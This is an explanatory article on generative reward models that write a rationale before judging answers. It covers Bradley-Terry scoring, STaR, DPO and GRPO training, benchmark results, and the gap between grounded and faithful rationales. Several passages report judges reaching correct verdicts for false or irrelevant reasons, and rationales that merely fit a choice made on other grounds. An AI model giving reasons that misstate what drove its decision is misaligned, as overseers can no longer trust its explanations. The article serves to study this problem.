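# Generative reward models that reason before judging: their strengths, and why their reasons often lack grounding

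## What is a reward model, and what changes when it writes its reasons first?

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt. Developers use its output to train a language model, or to pick the best of several answers that the language model has produced. The older kind, the scalar reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number with no explanation. A generative reward model (GenRM) is itself a language model. It first writes its reasons in prose (the rationale), then gives a verdict, which is either a choice between two answers or a score.

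When a reward model writes out its reasons, a reader can check them against the answers they discuss, which a score alone doesn't allow. Checking whether the reasons are accurate is separate from checking whether the verdict is right.

### Why training on human preferences needs a reward model

Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is easy to define in chess, but nobody has a formula for a request such as "explain this contract to my mother". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. They argued that a hand-written reward that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without satisfying anyone.

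People can usually recognise good behaviour when they see it, but a system may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to rate all of it would cost far too much. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to judge a small sample, trained a model to predict those judgments, and used the model to compute the rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For each judgment, a contractor watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which in some domains was easier than giving an absolute score.

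Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better one. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on these pairs. Then the policy, the language model being trained, wrote answers to another set of prompts. The reward model scored these answers without any human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

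Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time, so a reward model learns from noisy labels, roughly a quarter of which a second person would have reversed.

### From choices to scores

A label records only which answer won. To get from there to a score, both teams used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

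P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 differ by 1.0, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, and a score has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates who will win.

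Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log P(preferred answer wins). In the example, it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, and the more surprising label, B, changes the scores more. To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), with a layer that outputs one number.

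That change removes the model's ability to write, so it can't explain how it reached its score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists both among the weaknesses of scalar models. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong, using a school word problem. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus at $10 each, with 20% off for bundling those two. The solution being judged priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16, as if the $10 covered both services. The paper's scalar model, trained on correct and incorrect solutions, gave it a correctness score of 0.999. Its GenRM checked the solution step by step, wrote that the bundle should cost $16, and ended with "No".

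### What a generative reward model receives and writes

A GenRM keeps the layer that generates text. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure formally. Given a prompt x and answers y_a and y_b, the model R generates a judgment o, which contains both the rationale and the verdict. A fixed parsing function f then extracts the verdict f(o), either a or b, from an agreed place in the judgment and ignores everything else. So when a policy trains on these verdicts, the rationale affects it only by influencing the final verdict.

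The model's input consists of the user's request, the two answers, and instructions. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints its instructions in full. They tell the model to act as an impartial judge, set out its criteria, compare the answers in detail and, where useful, write a reference answer of its own. They also tell it to ignore the answers' order and length, and to put its verdict, A or B, between two tags at the end. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) prescribes more steps. Its model first classifies the request as "reasoning" or "chat". It solves the problem itself if the task is reasoning, or writes a weighted list of criteria and justifies them if the task is chat. It then quotes or paraphrases both answers, evaluates them and picks one.

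The best-known weakness of pairwise judging is that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) swapped the order of pairs of very similar answers, and GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases (Claude-v1 in 24%). To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed.

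In pointwise judging, each answer gets its own score. The pointwise version of J1 takes one answer at a time and writes its reasons, then a score from 0 to 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, let their model see several answers together but still extract a separate score from 1 to 10 for each. Zhang and colleagues instead add the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the rationale and use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the score.

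Because a GenRM samples its text, a second run can produce a different rationale and verdict, while a scalar model normally returns the same number. Zhang and colleagues make use of this variation by averaging the "Yes" probability over 32 rationales. For the television problem, the average was 0.0015.

Judging eight answers takes 28 pairwise comparisons but only eight pointwise scores. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences and drift when the judge model changes. To train a policy, a pairwise judge also has to produce a reward for each answer separately. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing each new answer with a fixed reference answer, estimating the probability p that the new one wins, and using log(p / (1 − p)) as the reward. The estimate comes from the model's token probabilities or from the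 share of votes over many samples. The reward formula is the inverse of the Bradley-Terry formula, and a p of 73% gives a reward of about 1.0.

### Prompted judges, trained judges and hidden thinking

Any capable chat model can act as a judge when prompted. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for a language model given a prompt but no further training, while Whitehouse and colleagues apply it to the model they trained. Not every prompted judge gives reasons. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes one whose prompt asks for a preference without an explanation.

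Training can change what the rationale focuses on. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark"; the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge wrote that the longer list was more comprehensive and could be more helpful. The version trained on preference pairs wrote that the user had asked for two, and chose the first answer. This is a single example picked by the people who trained the model, but it shows the kind of change they wanted.

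The first judges were prompted language models. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, and they counted its explanations as a benefit of the method. Trained judges soon followed. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J, all from 2023, though researchers built these mainly to evaluate models. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Mahan and colleagues at SynthLabs and Stanford trained language models to write a rationale and a verdict specifically as reward models. From 2025 reinforcement learning became the main training method, with Liu and colleagues' DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 all rewarded for a correct verdict regardless of the rationale. By early 2026 several groups had begun to check the rationales themselves.

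Reasoning models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and products often hide it from the user. In J1, this reasoning is the rationale, and only the verdict follows it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes a chain of reasoning, then critiques of the two answers, then the label. They assess the critiques but not the rest of the chain. A clear critique can follow confused reasoning, or omit a consideration that took up half of it, so a finding about displayed rationales doesn't necessarily apply to hidden reasoning.

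### Grounded reasons and faithful reasons

A "good" rationale can mean one that cites checkable facts about the answers, one that addresses what should decide the verdict given the user's request, or one that reports what actually determined the verdict. A rationale is grounded if it does the first two and faithful if it does the third. Discussions of GenRMs often conflate these meanings.

An invented case pulls them apart. A user wants a dinner recipe that takes under half an hour, for a guest with a peanut allergy. Answer A is a lentil soup, written as one dense paragraph. Answer B is a noodle dish in neat numbered steps, with crushed peanuts on top. A is clearly better, and three judges all choose it:

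- One writes that B takes fifty minutes. (It takes twenty.)
- Another writes that A gives a quantity for every ingredient and B does not. This is true, and beside the point.
- The last writes that B contains peanuts and the guest is allergic to them.

Only the peanut rationale is grounded, but all three judges get a perfect score on outcome accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label. Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "spurious correctness", and they found it even in strong models.

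*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called "Tips". OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same answer as human experts. One of its reasons was that this answer carried the heading "Under 100 Characters". It did not count the characters in either answer, and it missed that the losing answer never mentioned the product's name. Its rationale contained none of the four reasons the experts had listed.

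Whether a rationale is faithful is a separate question from whether it is grounded. If the judge that wrote about peanuts in fact picks whichever answer comes first, and A came first, its rationale is grounded but unfaithful. If the judge that wrote about quantities really does decide by quantities, its rationale is faithful but ungrounded, because it accurately reports a bad reason. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining what drives a reward model's preferences, includes this distinction in its prompt: "Explain the reward model's preference, not which response is actually better." Its candidate explanations include real improvements, such as better correctness, as well as needless length, formatting and a confident tone.

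A GenRM's rationale can be unfaithful even though the model writes it before the verdict. The model still has the two answers in its context when it generates the verdict, so the verdict can depend on them directly, and the rationale may just fit a choice the model would have made anyway. *TRACE* (2026) argues more generally that a model can produce a plausible chain of step-by-step reasoning because such words tend to go together in its training data, even when the chain did not cause the answer.

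A reader needs only the two answers to check the facts in a rationale. Checking whether the rationale addresses what is decisive also requires the request and some view of what matters in it, which is why researchers compare rationales with a reference written by a human expert or a stronger model. Someone testing faithfulness has to change the input, by swapping the two recipes or taking the peanuts out of B, and see whether the verdict changes, because faithfulness can't be judged from the text alone.

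## How are reward models trained to reason before they judge?

Preference pairs are enough to train a scalar reward model, but a GenRM also has to learn to write rationales, which few datasets contain. Some developers collect rationales, usually from another language model, and train the GenRM to imitate them. Others let the GenRM write its own and reward it whenever its verdict matches the label. Several designs since 2025 do both, one after the other.

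### Judging as next-token prediction

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token. At each position in a training text it gives every possible token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens the loss is

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

where each probability depends on all the text before that token. Zhang and colleagues trained their judges with this loss alone. In their simplest version, the model writes no rationale. It reads a maths problem and a proposed solution, and learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the solution is correct.

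In the version that reasons, the input ends with "Let's verify step by step", and the model is trained to imitate a rationale followed by the yes-or-no question and the verdict. Every token counts equally in the loss, so in a 300-token judgment the verdict contributes one term and the rationale nearly all the others. This training therefore mostly teaches the model to write like its examples, and the results depend heavily on how good those examples are.

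For two word puzzles (sorting a list of words, and joining their last letters), a program could write flawless rationales. For school maths, Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro both to solve the problems and to write rationales about the solutions. They warn that keeping only the rationales that end in the right verdict still leaves many poor ones, because a random guess gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. Suppose a model finds the mistake in 40% of faulty solutions and guesses on the rest. Then 40% of its rationales reach the right verdict for a good reason and another 30% by luck, so more than two in five of the rationales kept would be lucky guesses.

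To fix this, they showed Gemini a reference solution that had reached the correct final answer when it wrote each rationale, because mistakes are easier to spot with a correct solution alongside. They still filtered the rationales by verdict afterwards. Before training, they removed the reference solution from the input so that the judge would learn to check solutions without one. This procedure seems to have shaped the trained judge's output, which includes an "Expected Answer" beside a step that it rejects, although the judge now has to work out that answer itself.

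Zhang and colleagues also trained on several rationales for each solution, which they suspect reduces the harm from mistakes in any single rationale. They added correct solutions to the training data for the model to imitate, so that it practised solving problems as well as marking them. This improved its marking unless the share of solutions grew too large.

### Rationales written with the verdict in hand

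Unlike school maths problems, most of what people ask a chatbot has no reference solution. The method of Mahan and colleagues requires only preference pairs, which are pairs of responses labelled to show which one is preferred. They adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 technique for teaching language models to reason, and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model writes a rationale and a verdict for each pair. The researchers discard every judgment whose verdict contradicts the label, fine-tune the model on the rest, and repeat the process with the fine-tuned model.

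A training set that keeps only reasoning with a correct verdict excludes any pair the model keeps getting wrong. STaR adds these pairs by revealing the winner in the prompt and asking the model for reasons in its favour. Developers then delete the hint and train the model to write those reasons before it gives the verdict. The model therefore learns to reason first from examples that were written to justify a verdict already known.

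Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge entirely on such after-the-fact rationales. It did well on new pairs from the same dataset but poorly on a benchmark with other kinds of requests. They suspect the model was imitating text it would not have produced itself. On unfamiliar requests, it reverted to its own reasoning, which differed from the rationales it was trained on.

Basic STaR also throws away the wrong judgments, although they contain useful information about what to avoid. Another version of Mahan and colleagues' judge uses them through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse texts. Here both texts are judgments of the same two answers: w reaches the right verdict and l the wrong one. The loss is

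loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

π(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole of judgment w, π_ref(w) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant that the developers choose. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry loss for scalar models, with a change in log-probability in place of a score. At the start both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, the sigmoid returns 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made w about 150 times more probable and l about 150 times less. Each logarithm has then moved by 5, the bracket comes to 10, the sigmoid returns 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

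Training changes the probability of the whole text, including the rationale, but only the verdict determines which of the two judgments counts as better.

### How GRPO learns from verdicts

Reinforcement learning removes the need for example rationales. In outcome-only training, the judge writes a judgment, and a rule assigns a reward if the verdict matches the label. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to improve a language model's mathematics.

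A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the pair was. If the judge nearly always gets a pair right, another success is no news, whereas success on a pair that it usually gets wrong is worth reinforcing. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and this network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each one with the rest of its group:

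advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take the dinner recipe again. The lentil soup (A) should beat the noodles (B), because B contains peanuts and the guest is allergic to them. Suppose a judge in training writes four judgments of this pair:

| Reason given | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B takes fifty minutes (false) | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| Only A gives every quantity (true but beside the point) | A | 1 | +0.58 |
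| B contains peanuts | A | 1 | +0.58 |
| B has clearer steps | B | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean of the four rewards is 0.75, so three deviate from it by 0.25 and one by −0.75. The squared deviations average 0.1875, which makes the standard deviation 0.43. Dividing each deviation by 0.43 gives advantages of +0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the one. Rewards of 1 and −1, which several designs use, produce the same advantages. A program that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, gets a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +0.5 and −1.5.

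GRPO then applies a judgment's advantage to every token in it. Training therefore makes every word of the three winning judgments more likely, including the false claim about fifty minutes. It also makes every word of the losing judgment less likely, including the true remark about clear steps. The calculation does not distinguish the peanut rationale from the other two that chose A. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds that using a single value for all tokens can make the training signal noisier.

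For every token, the algorithm divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the model that wrote the group, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. To keep each update small, it clips the ratio. With a limit of 20%, for example, it gives a token in a rewarded judgment no further credit once the token's probability has risen by a fifth. It also limits updates by penalizing the model for moving away from a fixed reference copy, with a penalty much like the one that Ouyang and colleagues used.

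If all four verdicts are right, or all four wrong, every deviation is zero and the judge learns nothing from the group. Pairs that are far too easy or far too hard therefore waste computing time. But a nearly unanimous group has a small standard deviation, which makes the advantages larger, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In a group of eight, a single wrong verdict gets an advantage of −2.65, while each wrong verdict gets −1 when there are four.

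A judgment's length also affects how much each of its tokens counts in the original GRPO, which averages over the tokens of each output before it averages over the group. If three judgments have 200 tokens each and the one with the wrong verdict has 1,000, each token of the wrong judgment has a weight of 1/4,000. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning software now averages over all the group's tokens together, which raises that weight to 1/1,600. The original rule therefore penalizes each token of a long rationale with a wrong verdict less than the newer rule does.

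### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and scores

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM by combining imitation with GRPO. The judge first writes principles, the criteria it will apply to the request, and then critiques and scores each answer. Because the principles and critiques are in the same output, the reward for a judgment reinforces both.

The imitation stage gets the model used to this format. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each set of answers three times. Liu and colleagues discarded judgments that ranked the wrong answer first, and dropped a request as too easy if all three judgments were right. For requests so hard that three attempts rarely produced a correct judgment, they also sampled judgments with the best answer named in the prompt, as STaR does. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in the critiques it wrote with this hint, especially on reasoning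 tasks, and saw this as a reason to follow up with reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, on 186,000 filtered judgments and about 1.07 million examples of general instructions and answers.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model made four judgments on each of 237,000 examples. A judgment earned +1 if the best answer received the highest score outright, and −1 otherwise. Scores of 9 and 2 earned the same reward as scores of 6 and 5, so the rule trained the model to rank answers but not to decide how far apart their scores should be. Some examples contained a single answer to a question with a checkable solution. For these, a judgment earned +1 only if the score equaled the label, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Liu and colleagues removed the examples that a smaller model got right three times out of three, which were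 the most likely to produce unanimous groups.

Training included no reward for keeping to the format. Instead, a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model kept the output in the right format. The penalty's coefficient was 0.08, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat, and showed biases towards other kinds of task. On 128 GPUs, the imitation stage took 19.2 hours and the reinforcement learning stage took 15.6 hours.

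### Long reasoning, rewarded for the verdict

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains reasoning models to judge using GRPO alone. The starting models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so the training needed no example rationales about judging. The prompt lists general criteria, such as accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail, and instructs the judge not to favour an answer for its position or length. The judge must choose one answer, with no ties allowed, and receives a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

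The developers did not need to collect rationales, so they put their effort into the labels. They assembled about 420,000 preference pairs, including 160,000 from existing collections. For another 80,000, a small model wrote both answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the winner. The remaining 180,000 used questions with checkable answers. Small models answered each question several times, a program marked the results, and the developers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. No person chose the winner in at least three-fifths of the pairs, so outcome accuracy partly measures agreement with GPT-4o or with an answer key.

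RM-R1 puts a short imitation stage before the reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a preference pair with its label, and asked for a structured argument for the winner. They then trained the model to imitate about 8,700 of these arguments, each followed by the label. The arguments are after-the-fact rationales like those in STaR, but from much stronger models. Next, they trained the model with GRPO on a larger mixture of general, coding and maths pairs, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for any other output. An extra reward for correct formatting made no significant difference, because the imitation stage had already taught the format. They skipped the imitation stage for versions of RM-R1 built on models that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

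Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without the imitation stage. Without it, the judgments grew steadily longer, but training became unstable towards the end and the reward dropped sharply. With it, the judgments became shorter and then longer, while the reward rose smoothly.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of judge on a request for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge without the imitation stage praised one answer for its comprehensive, well-organised list and chose it. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, objected that some items, such as "vision loss", were not typical of the disease, and chose the other answer. Chen and colleagues present this as a judgment based on content instead of surface features. But vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, so part of RM-R1's criticism is doubtful, even in an example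 they picked to show the method's strengths.

*Think-RM* (2025) also follows an imitation stage with GRPO, but for a different reason. The models that write the example rationales are not specialists in judging, so their reasoning contains redundant steps, and a judge that imitates them becomes long-winded too. Reinforcement learning is meant to trim this redundancy. The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In another variant, the labels also record how strongly one answer beats the other, on a scale from −3 to 3 that excludes zero. An exact match gets the full reward, and the right winner with the wrong strength gets part of it. This reward is more detailed but still depends only on the verdict.

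### GRAM-R²: learning from pairs without labels

All of these designs need labelled pairs, and good labels are expensive. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) extended a small set of human rationales to a much larger set of pairs, many of them without labels. They began with HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 40,500 preference pairs in which people also wrote feedback on the answers and compared them. They used it to train what they call a preference-proving model, which takes a pair and its label and writes an argument for that label. They reason that a model needs less data to learn to explain a given preference than to predict one.

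The proving model then wrote several candidate rationales for each of a million pairs that had labels but no reasons. To pick the best candidate, they compared how probable it was in context with how probable it was on its own:

score = −log p(rationale, given the pair and label) / log p(rationale alone)

Both logarithms are negative, so the score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Suppose a detailed rationale has a log-probability of −100 on its own and −50 given the pair and the label. Its score is −0.5. A stock sentence such as "A is clearer and more helpful" might have −30 on its own and −27 in context, for a score of −0.9. Rationales that fit this pair and few others therefore score higher, but the score doesn't measure whether they are true.

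The reward model itself, in versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters, learned by imitation to write the rationale and then the label. After the first million pairs, it went through three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each round had three steps:

1. The current reward model judged every pair several times, and the majority verdict became the label. The developers discarded labels in which the model had low confidence.
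2. The proving model wrote a rationale for each remaining label. Simple rules removed rationales that were too long, malformed or missing.
3. The developers retrained the reward model on the new examples together with the earlier ones.

The reward model writes its own rationales in the first step, but only its labels go into the training data. Wang and colleagues preferred the proving model's rationales because that model specialises in writing them. But the proving model has learned to write a rationale for whatever label it receives, so a wrong label that gets past the filters enters the training data with a rationale supporting it.

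After self-training, the reward model learned directly from the human rationales in HelpSteer3. The procedure uses no reinforcement learning, so the model gets no reward for a correct verdict. Labels still affect the training because they determine which answer each rationale supports.

### Combining several judgments

All of these designs can sample several judgments of the same answers to steady the verdict, though they combine them differently.

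Zhang and colleagues call their average of the "Yes" probabilities majority voting, although it also reflects the confidence of each verdict. In one of their examples, the solution to a geometry problem contains an algebra mistake. The judge finds the mistake in the printed rationale and answers "No", but the average "Yes" probability over 32 rationales is 0.438, so many of the others probably missed it. A reader who saw only the printed rationale would overestimate the judge's certainty.

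For pairwise judges, one can sample several verdicts and take the majority, as Mahan and colleagues do with 32 samples. If each verdict is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time, so voting amplifies whichever verdict the model already favors. Real verdicts share the model's systematic errors, so they aren't fully independent, and extra votes help less than this calculation suggests.

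DeepSeek-GRM scores each answer, so Liu and colleagues sample several judgments and add up each answer's scores. They shuffle the answers before each sample to cancel out any preference for a position. The answer with the highest total may not be the one that wins the most judgments. If three judgments score two answers 7–6, 7–6 and 3–9, the first answer wins two of the three, but the second has the higher total, 21 to 17. Summing also makes the scale finer, since one judgment allows only ten possible scores, while 32 judgments can total anywhere from 32 to 320.

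Some of the sampled judgments will be poor, so Liu and colleagues trained another model to filter them out. This meta reward model is a scalar model that reads a complete judgment, including its principles and critiques, and estimates whether it is correct. By default, DeepSeek-GRM keeps the half of the judgments with the highest estimates and adds up only their scores. Although this meta-judge assesses another judge's rationale, its training labels recorded only whether the judgment ranked the right answer first. It can therefore learn what the rationales behind correct verdicts tend to look like, but its training gives it no direct information about whether the reasons are grounded.

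A pairwise judge compares two answers at a time, so its judgments must be combined when there are more. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes two kinds of tournament for this. A round robin compares every answer with every other and converts the results into Elo ratings, which can serve as rewards for training a policy. A knockout drops the loser of each comparison, which is enough to find a single best answer. For 32 answers, a round robin takes 496 comparisons and a knockout takes 31. With majority voting over five votes per comparison, even the knockout requires 155 rationales, whereas a scalar model would compute 32 numbers.

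## When does reasoning make the verdict more accurate than a scalar score?

Writing 155 rationales to choose among 32 answers makes sense only if the verdicts are right more often than a scalar model's. Researchers check this on benchmarks of preference pairs with known labels. GenRMs do best on problems that a judge has to work through, such as mathematics and code. Elsewhere their lead is small, and on some tests scalar models are more accurate.

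### What the benchmarks measure

Most recent comparisons use RM-Bench, JudgeBench or RewardBench 2.

RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. The two answers in a pair differ subtly in content, and the benchmark also varies their style. The better answer has more detail and formatting in easy pairs, but the worse answer has more in hard pairs. A judge that rewards detail and formatting does well on the easy pairs, but its accuracy can fall below 50% on the hard ones.

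JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, so its labels don't depend on taste. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 620 pairs: 308 on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, 149 on reasoning problems, 90 on competition mathematics and 73 on contest programming. Most published scores cover a subset of 350 pairs. A pairwise judge sees the two answers in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct one each time, so random guessing earns 25%. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and random guessing earns 50%.

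RewardBench 2 is broader. The same study lists its items as 475 on factual errors, 160 on detailed instructions, 183 on mathematics, 450 on when to comply with or refuse a risky request, and 495 on whether an answer to an ordinary query is good and on topic. Older papers use its predecessor, RewardBench, which covers chat, safety, mathematics and code.

### The first comparisons

To test judges, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024 had a language model write several solutions to each problem, had the judge pick one, and counted how often the pick was correct. With their GenRM as the judge, the picks were correct on 93.4% of grade-school problems, compared with 73% when the model made one attempt without a judge. Any competent judge would have produced part of that gain.

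The lead over a scalar model was much smaller. Both kinds of judge learned from grade-school mathematics only, and then faced harder exams:

| Exam | Scalar model | GenRM |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The gap widens as the problems differ more from the training data. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the GenRM needed five solutions to match the scalar model's performance with 32. However, judging them took more computation. The GenRM averaged the verdicts from 32 rationales for each solution, so it wrote about 160 rationales, while the scalar model computed 32 scores.

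Mahan and colleagues separated familiar from unfamiliar requests more clearly. They started every model from Llama 3.1 8B and trained it first on UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 pairs of responses to general requests. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the scalar model, a generative model that gives no rationale, and their best reasoning judge all scored 73–74%. On RewardBench, which was new to all of them, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the generative model without rationales scored 78.9%, and the scalar model scored lower than both.

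The second training set, UltraInteract, contains mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs, the scalar model scored about 94% and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the scalar model did worse than chance, while the judge without rationales scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%. But training on reasoning problems lowered the reasoning judge's accuracy on the remaining RewardBench pairs to 75.0%, three points below the untrained Llama model acting as a judge.

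These scores come from a majority vote over 32 judgments. In the UltraFeedback experiment, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the reasoning judge's 3.0-point lead over the version without rationales, so that lead might disappear with a single judgment.

### Does the form of the score matter by itself?

Besides writing reasons, a GenRM expresses its verdict through word probabilities instead of a scoring layer. Using word probabilities might affect accuracy on unfamiliar requests even without reasoning.

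Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied how much the form of a reward can matter. They compared an ordinary scalar model, which they call explicit, with an implicit reward model. The implicit kind has no scoring layer. Its reward for answer y comes from the probability that a language model gives to the answer itself:

reward = β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

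This is the DPO ratio, applied to the answers rather than to judgments of them. Both kinds of model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing replies, labelled as better, and four disagreeing ones. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to tell them apart perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, meaning they preferred the wrong reply almost every time.

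The mathematics of training explains the difference. Inside a language model, a list of numbers h represents the prompt and answer read so far, and it captures much of their meaning. Suppose that training leaves these representations fixed and adjusts only the final layer. One training step on a pair then changes an explicit model's score for some new answer by

change = η × g × h(new) · [ h(preferred) − h(rejected) ]

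where η is the step size, g is a positive number that grows when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The new answer's score rises if its representation lies closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. A paraphrase has a similar representation, so it gains too. The corresponding formula for an implicit model contains extra coefficients that depend on which tokens the answers share, and these can be negative. Raising the reward of one wording can therefore lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

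The researchers also ruled out the explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point once. It reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks, though it could not produce a single valid cycle.

Explicit models can lose their advantage over implicit ones in new domains. With six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit versions were more accurate on familiar kinds of answers and on paraphrased or translated ones, but the implicit versions did as well or better in the new domains of mathematics and code.

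Razin and colleagues also tested a generative variant that answers whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as its reward. Their main conclusions about explicit models held for it too. This variant writes no rationale, so the study gives no evidence on whether reasoning helps. It does suggest that verdicts expressed as words lack the fragility of implicit rewards. Zhang and colleagues' baselines included a judge trained with DPO, which is an implicit reward model, so their GenRM's lead over it may partly reflect that fragility.

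### Recent scores and how to read them

By early 2026, the published gaps looked much larger. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang et al.) lists the scalar Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 70.5% on RM-Bench and 65.0% on JudgeBench, and the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 at 83.9% and 78.8%.

Most of RM-R1's lead over the scalar model on RM-Bench comes from mathematics, where it is 32.6 points ahead, and code, where it is 17.5 points ahead. It leads by only 2.4 points in chat and 1.1 in safety, where the scalar model already scores 94.3%.

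This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The Skywork model dates from 2024 and builds on Gemma 2, whereas this version of RM-R1 started from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Their preference data also differed. The table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, the 2025 successor to the Skywork scalar models it includes, so it doesn't show how RM-R1 compares with the strongest scalar models. It also doesn't show that every language model asked to judge will beat a scalar one, since GPT-4o scored 72.5% on RM-Bench and only 59.8% on JudgeBench.

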